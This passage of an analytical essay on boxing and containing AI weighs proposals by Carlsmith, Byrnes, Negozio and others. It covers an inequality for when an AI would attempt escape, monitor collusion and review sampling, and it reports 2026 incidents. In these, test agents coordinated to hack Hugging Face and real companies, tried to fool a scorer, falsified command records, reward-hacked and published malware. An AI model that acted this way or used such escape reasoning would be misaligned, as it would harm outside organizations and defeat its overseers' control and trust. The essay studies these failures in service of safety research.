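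Neither the counterfactual oracle nor BoMAI protects people from acting on a harmful answer. Dai worried that BoMAI might win high rewards by giving the operator a world view that made him feel generous toward it, and that he would then spread the idea outside. BoMAI would not have aimed to spread it, but the idea could be very persuasive and bad for humanity. Cohen replied that surprising effects are much less likely when nothing is trying to produce them. A catastrophe is therefore less likely than with a system planning one, but a convincing mistake could still do ordinary harm. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. But he would have to be sure which of his later actions might help carry out the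 threat.

A counterfactual oracle can cause harm even when its answer is correct and it has no ill will. If it truthfully reports that a bank would probably fail even if nobody read the report, publishing the answer could start a panic immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adopts the counterfactual question for an AI that only makes predictions, and adds a second copy to estimate whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy doesn't change the prediction, and people can use its estimate to decide whether to release the answer. The second copy needs a definition of harm, as does the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, and a box's clock and door can't provide one.

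## 2022 to 2025: the case for containing systems that may be misaligned

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI are designs for systems far more capable than people, but language models posed a more immediate problem for researchers. By 2022 these models could write working code and answer questions in many fields, and developers seemed likely to have systems of roughly human ability for some time before anyone built a superintelligence.

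This weakens the argument that boxing is either ineffective or unnecessary, because that argument assumes a system far more capable than its guards. A system of roughly human ability could also do valuable work, including alignment research, before anyone has established what its goals are. Researchers in a field called AI control now design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be misaligned.

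"Roughly human ability" is an average over many skills, though, and a box has to withstand the specific skills that help a system get out. A model might be superhuman at one of these, such as finding flaws in software, while being worse than its guards at planning a long project and mediocre at most other things.

### Option control and motivation control

In the 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in detail for combining two kinds of safeguard, which correspond closely to Bostrom's two classes. Motivation control shapes what an AI wants, while option control, which includes boxing, shapes what it can do and the consequences of its actions. Both aim to stop an AI from going rogue, meaning seeking or keeping power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

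Carlsmith thinks the debate has concentrated on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would work however bad the AI's motives were. Most cooperation between people depends on something less extreme. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and they don't require that every citizen could safely rule the world.

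Older writing on AI risk paid little attention to option control because it mostly considered a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure and can choose another method if it dislikes one, so it will take over if it sees even a modest benefit in doing so. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities grow very fast, but he doesn't think people should take it for granted. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, and developers could have used them to find and repair weaknesses in their security.

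### When an escape attempt is worth the risk

Carlsmith treats an AI's decision about going rogue as a choice between its best rogue option and its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how likely she is to succeed, how much she minds breaking in, what would happen if she failed, and how satisfied she is with her job.

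A simple inequality captures the main trade-off. Let G be what a system would gain from a successful attempt, compared with continuing to cooperate, and let L be what it would lose from a failed one. Both are measured by the system's own standards. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile for the system when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L)

| Gain from success (G) | Loss from failure (L) | The system tries when its chance of success is above |
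|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Any positive amount | 0 | 0% |

Suppose any system that tries to escape a box has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The system in the first row would take that chance, while the one in the second row would try only if its chances were better than even. The second system is still misaligned, but its milder ambitions make the same box enough to contain it. Developers who can't fully align a system can therefore still get by with a weaker box if they moderate the system's ambitions.

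The last row is the worst case for a box, because a system with nothing to lose will try any exit that might work. A model might be in that position if it expected its developers to delete it soon whatever it did, or if nobody noticed failed attempts. A system that expects to be caught has something to lose, so monitoring helps even when it can't prevent every escape.

Developers can also change both numbers by making cooperation more attractive. In the first row, suppose they improve the system's situation by 4 units as long as it cooperates. Success is then only 5 units better than cooperating, and failure is 5 units worse. The system will now attempt an escape only if its chance of success is above 50 percent, even though the box and the system's values have not changed.

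The inequality is a simplification, and developers could easily misuse it. They don't know G or L for a real system, and a system trying to look harmless would hide them. The value of p is the system's own estimate, which may be wrong. A system that overestimates its chances may try to escape and get caught, which at least warns the developers, while one that underestimates them may stay in a weak box for months and leave when it learns more. Greater capability tends to raise p, so a system that stayed last year may try to leave this year, and if escape were certain to succeed, only a system with nothing to gain from it would stay.

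### Paying an AI to cooperate

Carlsmith takes seriously the idea of rewarding cooperation, but mainly for AIs that couldn't easily seize power. A dominant superintelligence could take whatever people offered it and more.

Even with weaker systems, developers may not know what to offer, because the goals they are worried about are the ones the AI is hiding. They could promise to store a copy of the AI and reward it later, once better tools let them find out what it wanted. They must also avoid rewards that weaken the box, such as more computing power or more freedom. Small rewards should work best if the AI, or some part of its motivation, is easily satisfied. If it would cooperate only in return for a large share of the world's resources, that is probably too much to offer.

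The AI also has to believe the offer. Researchers have already made false promises to models in experiments, and a capable model may know this. Carlsmith suggests setting up a channel for real offers that nobody ever uses to lie. Such a channel may conflict with alignment tests that rely on deceiving the model, for example with a fake escape route, unless developers keep the two strictly apart.

Threats would be another way to make failure worse for an AI, but Carlsmith opposes them, partly because an AI's suffering might matter morally. He also fears a future in which powerful agents threaten one another, because carrying out a threat means deliberately making things worse for someone. He does not count retraining an AI after bad behavior as a threat, as long as developers don't do it mainly because the AI dislikes it.

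### Strategies that people can neither foresee nor recognize

According to Carlsmith, the main limit on option control is that a very capable AI may use strategies people could not have thought of, or could not recognize as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. People can't block a strategy in advance if they can't foresee it. They may still be able to stop the AI by watching it, but only if they understand what they see.

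Watching for an attack is usually easier than blocking every possible route in advance. Carlsmith imagines asking a skilled art thief to guard a painting against an equally skilled thief. The guard could have thought of any particular plan, but there may be far too many plans to block, and most may look innocent until the painting is gone. A guard who recognizes the theft in progress only has to deal with the plan the other thief actually uses.

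Oversight can also fail because there isn't enough of it. Suppose an AI needs five harmful actions to escape and people review one action in every thousand. The chance that they review none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 percent. Reviewing more actions helps, but people must also respond quickly. If a monitor flags the escape at midnight and nobody reads the warning until morning, the review may come too late.

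Cheap and reliable AI monitors would solve much of this, but monitoring a superintelligence would probably require superhuman monitors, and developers would need to know whether they could trust them. If the monitor is another copy of the system it watches, the two might cooperate against the developers. Developers can test such a monitor by showing it faked attacks to see whether it reports them. But a superintelligence might find ways to collude that people could not foresee or recognize, so developers still could not be sure they could trust the monitor. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted AIs for this purpose "extremely dicey".

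Developers can test a box by trying to break it. If they suspect an escape route with five steps, they can ask a testing team to attempt each step separately, so that nobody completes the whole route. A successful attack shows them what to repair, but a failed attack is weaker evidence because another, equally capable attacker might still succeed.

Carlsmith therefore recommends using both option control and motivation control as fully as possible, but expects option control to be most useful with early systems. Ideally, these systems could help a great deal with alignment but could not overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He thinks heavy reliance on restricting AI systems' options should be temporary, and that developers need a mature science of motivation control well before they build a superintelligence.

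This position accepts much of the strong claim for superintelligence but rejects it for the systems that come first. It is hard to tell when the period of those earlier systems has ended. If a model's strategies go beyond what its guards can recognize, the first sign might be that the guards stop finding anything wrong, but they would also find nothing wrong if the model were behaving well.

### A race during training

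Byrnes is less optimistic about getting useful work from a misaligned system. In the January 2026 revision of his account of AGI safety, he still does not see how boxing could lead to solving the safety problem, because people will act on what a boxed system produces, and because a laboratory with a carefully restricted AGI has limited time before another group builds a dangerous one. The restricted system would have to be powerful enough to help with that threat, and he is skeptical that developers could get such help from a misaligned AGI. He concludes that the options for safety without alignment are either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building AGI.

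Yet he strongly favors better sandboxes. The AGI he has in mind learns from scratch, so its goals will be unpredictable and possibly dangerous for some time. Until its developers have made it corrigible, it needs a place where it can act without doing real damage. He describes this as a race between the developers shaping its motives and the AGI escaping.

A sandbox that would eventually fail can still be enough if it holds until the system's motives are reliable. Suppose the developers need ten weeks to make them reliable, but the system would learn to break out of an ordinary sandbox in the eighth week. A stronger sandbox that held until the twelfth week would solve the problem, and so would a training method that worked in seven weeks. Containment and alignment partly substitute for each other here, but neither would be any use alone, because a sandbox only postpones the escape if there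 is no progress on motives.

Byrnes wants these sandboxes to be easy to use, so that developers will choose them over less secure ones. He hopes training a powerful new model on a machine without a network connection will one day seem an obvious precaution, but he thinks the field is moving in the opposite direction.

His argument only partly applies to language models. They start with some knowledge of the outside world, so they may be much closer to being able to escape when the race begins. That makes a secure sandbox more urgent but also harder to build.

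### Arguments for putting containment first

Some writers instead prioritize containment over alignment, arguing that isolating a machine is a clear engineering task, while solving alignment could take decades. They also say that even partial containment gives people more time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic.

That comparison is unfair to alignment because it leaves out the case where a partially aligned system is also boxed. Partial alignment can then make the box sufficient, as in the second row of the table. Partial containment can also be catastrophic, since a dangerous system may need to escape only once. The argument is stronger on timing, because if powerful systems arrive before alignment is solved and developers insist on running them, a box may be the main protection available.

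The same writers object to comparing containment with a chess game against a much stronger player. People decide how this game starts, so they can give themselves a king and three rooks and leave the opponent only a king. The opponent then can't win, however skilled it is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence can overcome every obstacle. But chess players can see all the pieces, while the builders of a box can't be sure they have found all its flaws.

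To counter persuasion, guards would work in shifts, the system would give only dry, technical answers, and the people who talk to it would have no means of releasing it. These rules would have made Yudkowsky's AI-box games much harder for the AI player. They offer less protection against a harmful design that engineers build because it looks useful.

In their view, even a misaligned system that produced only text and images could do very valuable research in medicine, materials and mathematics. It would have a reason to cooperate, because developers would soon redesign a system that gave useless answers. But like Bostrom's incentives, this incentive works only on a system with suitable goals. So even this case for containment relies first on the system's motives, as we would expect if the weak claim is true.

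A more technical proposal holds that sandboxing can be secure at almost no extra cost. Developers would make the computation fully deterministic by removing the system's access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness. Hardware errors might still flip a bit occasionally, but the system could learn almost nothing about the outside world from these random errors. Developers would also choose training data that taught the system science but nothing about people, which would make it hard for the system to manipulate its guards.

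Withholding knowledge from a system makes it much less useful, though removing its clock may make little difference. A system that designs computer chips needs to know how present factories work, which tools engineers have and what customers want. One that develops medicines needs to know human biology. Removing every clue about people from a language model's training data would also be extremely hard. The sandbox might not slow the program down, but the program could do far fewer of the jobs people want done.

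### Who checks the work of a contained researcher

If containment is temporary, people must use that time to solve alignment. Many researchers hope that contained AIs could do much of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that people should first aim to build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and it could then work on the remaining problems much faster than people could.

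A box can stop an AI that does research from copying itself to another computer, but it can't show whether the research is correct. Developers will rely on the results when they decide whether to release a more powerful system. A misaligned AI could do enormous harm by sabotaging its results or holding back its best ideas, without trying to escape.

How easily people could catch bad work depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

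- Some tasks have a numerical score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief.
- Ordinary experimental science has no single score, but researchers can repeat experiments and test new predictions.
- Conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with a system nobody has built, can mostly be judged only by thinking and arguing about it.

He is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds because people have a good record of judging science. Their record is much worse on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy and politics, where disagreements often last for centuries. He hopes that AIs could first do a lot of experimental work, including tests of better ways to check research, and that people could then use those methods to check conceptual work.

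Anthropic has studied automated alignment researchers on tasks near the easy end of this range. It chose ten alignment failures, each with its own metric, and used small target models such as Qwen3.5-2B and Phi-4-mini. One of the failures was sycophancy, in which the model abandons the truth to agree with a user. A person can check whether the sycophancy score has improved without trusting whoever proposed the remedy. It is much harder to check whether the same remedy would work on a far more capable model that knew how people were scoring it.

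Research can also mislead people when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a sequence of AI agents in which each generation helps human researchers align the next. At each stage, the researchers use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next agent isn't scheming against them. Much of the work behind that estimate has no clear standard of success, and human judgment of such work is systematically flawed. Errors may therefore go unnoticed, and researchers may draw an overconfident conclusion even from correct results.

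For example, suppose the researchers think a new agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They then receive five studies, each with a result that is four times as likely if the agent is safe than if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the agent is safe rise to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9 percent. But if all five used the same test, they may be worth no more than one study, in which case the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Treating those five studies as independent would then overstate the probability of safety, even if every study was accurate.

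*Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* adds that people are already not very good at catching errors in model outputs, and that handing alignment research over to AI systems might go well enough at first to make people complacent. The early tasks will probably be the easiest to check, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks that are harder to check.

Carlsmith still thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. The difficulties don't refute him, but they limit how much boxing can help. A box protects outsiders while the AI works, but people need some other reason to believe what the AI tells them about its successor.

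### Several superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that superintelligences check each other's alignment without human involvement. The protocol puts several superintelligences of very different designs in separate boxes, where they cannot communicate with people or directly with each other. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, ask to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another's submission. The others judge these submissions without seeing one another's verdicts.

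The idea resembles a story about students who blame a flat tire for missing an exam. Their professor separates them and asks each one which tire it was. Truthful students will agree, but those who invented the story probably won't. In the protocol, the largest set of AIs that usually agree with one another becomes the "consistent group", and its majority decides which judgments were correct. An AI gains reputation by judging correctly. It leaves its box when its reputation is high and several other AIs with high reputations have accepted its proof.

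Negozio proves that this method will almost certainly identify the honest AIs if the AIs judge enough submissions. Suppose two honest AIs each make mistakes 10 percent of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). He assumes that a pair containing a dishonest AI agrees only half the time. With ten AIs, at least two of them honest, his formula implies that about 200 submissions are enough to tell the honest AIs from the dishonest ones with 99 percent probability.

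The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about dishonest AIs, which is doubtful. Two AIs that always give the wrong answer, or two that approve everything, agree every time without communicating. If such AIs outnumber the honest ones, they become the consistent group. A misaligned AI could also judge hundreds of routine submissions truthfully and then lie about the one proof that mattered. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, which the theorem excludes by assuming that mistakes are independent from one submission to the next.

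Hidden messages are another weakness. Negozio offers a large reward for reporting them and argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it. But the AI it was meant for might read the message and keep quiet if it expected to gain more from cooperating with the sender than from the reward.

One of his rules is not to destroy the remaining AIs after releasing the first, because an AI that expected to be destroyed would have little to lose by trying to escape. This fits the earlier inequality well.

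The protocol also depends on boxes that it doesn't explain how to build. Negozio says that people must first work out how to contain a superintelligence and how to make several that are very different from one another. A defender of the strong claim would reply that nobody can build such boxes for misaligned superintelligences, in which case the protocol cannot begin.

Negozio acknowledges that using many boxes, even good ones, raises the risk that at least one will fail. If each of ten boxes has an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. He also suggests running several copies of the whole process in parallel as a precaution against releasing a misaligned AI. Five copies would need fifty boxes, which would raise the chance of at least one failure to about 64 percent. To reduce that to 2 percent, each box could have only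 about a one in 2,500 chance of failing.

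## July to September 2026: agents leave their test environments and observers disagree about why

Until the summer of 2026, the dispute over boxing rested mainly on thought experiments, proofs and games. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had reached or attacked systems outside their tests. Most of the agents were doing cybersecurity exercises, and nobody had asked them to target outsiders. The agents overcame a barrier in some incidents but faced none in others, although in Anthropic's case the instructions described one.

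### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave its account on August 26 in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It had run the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most its models could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

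*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. ExploitGym's builders had not intended this.

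OpenAI started the runs on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed signs of the others and left a message asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

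Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

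Wijk and colleagues judge that this was also the main reason the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for the answers themselves. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists that as one of the less common reasons. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which an AGI breaks out of a Super Mario game to raise its points.

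Early reports made the agents sound more innocent than they were. In July, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune concluded that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. The transcripts support Carreira's suggestion that there was no malice, but they contradict Fortune's conclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage quickly took part. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* pointed to one that did not, having reasoned that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

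The impossible tasks did much to start this behavior. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that expects to fail anyway has nothing to lose by looking for a way out. Some agents used nearly the same argument to recruit a volunteer for an experiment that would probably ruin the volunteer's run. They looked for an agent that believed it had already spoiled its score, and pointed out that it had no score left to lose.

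OpenAI had another incident after it had begun tightening its precautions. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI then paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model.

### Barriers that existed only in the instructions

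OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. In each run, the model had to capture a flag from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

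The three models reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
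- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had first reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it ended the attack.

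Telling a model that it has no internet access describes its surroundings but doesn't forbid anything. In these runs the description was false, which made the problem worse, because a model that believes nothing real is within reach will treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly marked which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt would have set a rule, but it would still have worked only if the model followed it.

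Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description is reasonable for a model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation. By Christiano's definition such a model may be aligned, since it was trying to do what its operator wanted and was wrong about the facts. The description fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model continued after it knew it was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It first concluded that it was not in a simulation, then reversed that conclusion on weak evidence and continued. A model that tends to convince itself it has permission may be no safer than one that ignores the rules. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. It also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

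The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a related problem that same month. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reports that AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* puts Mythos 5's rate at about one test in five.

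No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or tried to, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The sandbox protected AISI's other machines, but no technical safeguard protected people outside AISI. One Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, mistakenly believing this would give it control of a machine inside the exercise. It invented a second person to vouch for the code. A bystander who read the code warned publicly that it was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

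This agent also considered whether its surroundings were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still treated the project's developers as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's agents faced a barrier and worked hard to defeat it, so their behavior is evidence about how much effort a model will put into getting out. In the Anthropic and AISI runs, the way to the internet was open. In the notation used earlier, P(F | U) was already 1 before the model did anything, and outsiders' safety depended entirely on what the model believed and was disposed to do. News coverage often treated all these events as breakouts. The introduction to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, for example, describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models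 as having broken through a sandbox.

### Neglected precautions or misaligned agents

Many security practitioners thought the companies had simply neglected basic precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

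OpenAI's own timeline supports them. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents generated so much traffic that they crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, the day before the new message board appeared. It did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

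OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, but the missed alarms explain only why the agents were able to continue, not why hundreds of them set out to attack a company they knew was off limits. Many safety researchers thought the second question was more important. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should find out what motives drive such incidents and how training produces those motives. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

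OpenAI found a partial explanation in its training records. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained access it wasn't supposed to have and changed the time directly. It received the reward because the post now showed the requested time. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The model was learning that it could earn rewards by looking for another route when the intended one was blocked. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

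CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report sums up the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. It describes the case as an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents to coincide. That is probably true of the attack as a whole, but by OpenAI's account the underlying habits developed over months of training, and on tasks unrelated to hacking.

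The evidence about motives has serious gaps. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behavior arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The three investigators had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Commenters on LessWrong objected to these terms, and one argued that nobody should call the investigation independent. The investigation is still much better evidence than a company's account alone.

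Both explanations can be true. As in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, either a better box or better-behaved agents would have prevented the attack. The practical disagreement is over whether developers should first improve the box or the agents' behavior.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan addressed this disagreement in a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They think both communities have a point and that the polarization between them is counterproductive. They use "alignment" for changes to the AI system itself, such as further training, and "control" for measures outside it, including containment and monitoring.

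They argue that alignment helps but is not enough to prevent such incidents. They say OpenAI failed to use known control measures that would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, and that ordinary standards of organizational governance would have stopped it too. They therefore agree with security practitioners that this is primarily a security problem, but they reject the idea that companies only need to apply thirty-year-old methods to a new kind of program. Controlling agents is not a solved problem, they write, and it will remain feasible only if investment keeps pace with the agents' abilities.

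They ask for three kinds of investment: research on controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They want control to be both a job in its own right and a part of every job, as cybersecurity is. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Neither alignment nor control helps against someone who uses an agent to do harm, so they call for separate defenses against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

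Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the safety community mainly about what an agent's escape means. They think safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because those researchers assume an endless list of harms will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would identify particular harms and defend against each. They also expect additional work on control to achieve more than additional work on alignment.

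This last claim is plausible for now. Suppose that every unsafe agent escapes a neglected sandbox, and that known precautions would contain nine in ten of them. Adopting those precautions would cut the risk to a tenth, and alignment research would have to correct nine in ten unsafe agents to achieve the same reduction. But containment has this advantage because the sandbox was neglected. Once a company has taken the easy precautions, each further improvement to the sandbox will probably take more effort.

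There may also be easy ways to improve the models' own behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and standing instructions from its commercial coding product could cut the rate at which its models compromised systems outside an ExploitGym task to less than 1 percent of the original. The instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds, are text given to an already trained model, so they don't fit clearly on either side of Kapoor and Narayanan's division. But they work only if the model is inclined to follow them.

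Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, partly because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Their poor concealment is less reassuring than it looks, because Greenblatt reports that the agents at OpenAI rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They tried to fool an automated scorer, and in at least 96 transcripts they falsified the record of what a command had done, though only in small and obvious tests. Nobody has seen how well such agents could hide from human investigators if they tried.

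OpenAI found that its coding product's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. This supports the claim that known methods would have worked, but the same caution applies here because the agents in those runs hadn't been trying to get past such a reviewer.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise during a model's development or testing. They say they underestimated how unevenly AI abilities grow, and so how quickly agents could improve at hacking.

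### Green and Mickens

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, approaches the question from outside AI safety and describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He is scathing about OpenAI's security, criticizing the company for the missed warnings and for rebuilding the crashed machine in July without repairing a flaw that had been public for weeks. By July 19, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

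Green thinks the problem extends beyond OpenAI. He cites the incidents at Anthropic and a case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. He suspects that most such events remain unknown, because outside investigators kept finding more traces of agents on public sites, and he cites the September incident as a sign that agents were still getting out. The recurrence is hard to square with either explanation. If a competent sandbox is easy to supply, it would be surprising for OpenAI to still lack one after two months of such scrutiny. OpenAI also had not achieved the better alignment that the other explanation calls for.

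James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who works on security, told the Harvard Gazette in early August that he wants much stronger sandboxes. His research group had published a paper the year before on hardware and software that would make escapes harder, and some people had told him then that he was guarding against science fiction. But he thinks the problem goes beyond neglect, because the incidents show that even leading companies can't guarantee that a model will be aligned in every situation, and that researchers still have trouble defining aligned behavior, let alone enforcing it.

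Mickens sees the sandbox as partly a way to enforce alignment. People decide what a model may do, and hardware and software keep it within those limits when it misbehaves. On this view containment is more than a stopgap, but someone still has to decide what counts as misbehavior. Mickens asks whether that should be companies or governments, and in which countries.

He was also more skeptical than most about the companies' accounts, which he called plausible but hard to verify. Some security researchers suspected that escapes had happened before and that the companies were now publicizing them to make their models look powerful. The August reports partly addressed these suspicions by documenting embarrassing mistakes in detail and tracing the behavior back to May, but they could not show how many incidents other companies had kept private.

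### An ordinary goal and a poor box

The incidents are good evidence for one step in the case against boxing, the assumption that a contained system would have a reason to get out. Critics had assumed this since Vinge, and skeptics could reply that they were projecting human wishes onto a machine. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and that goal was reason enough to get out once something outside the barrier appeared useful.

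The goal did not have to be long-term, either. Byrnes links the urge to escape to preferences about the world weeks or months ahead, but these runs lasted days at most. BoMAI, the short-sighted agent in a sealed room, is supposed to stay inside because nothing outside can affect its reward before the episode ends. OpenAI's agents believed that outside information could change their score while there was still time to use it, so a short-term goal gave them no reason to stay. Although each run was scored separately, some agents sacrificed their own runs to help others, which is close to the cooperation between copies that Rubi and Johannes had worried about.

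The strong claim requires more than a motive. It concerns a system far more capable than its guards, held in a well-built box, and the incidents meet neither condition. These agents were fast, numerous and very good at finding flaws in software, but they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and Hugging Face locked the last of them out on July 13. Staff at OpenAI had seen the warnings and let the tests go on, and Anthropic's barrier was missing, so the incidents don't show whether a well-built box would have held. If anything, the Anthropic runs count against the part of the strong claim that says boxing adds nothing to alignment. Where a model was trying to do what it was asked and had misjudged its surroundings, a working network barrier would have protected three organizations from its mistake.

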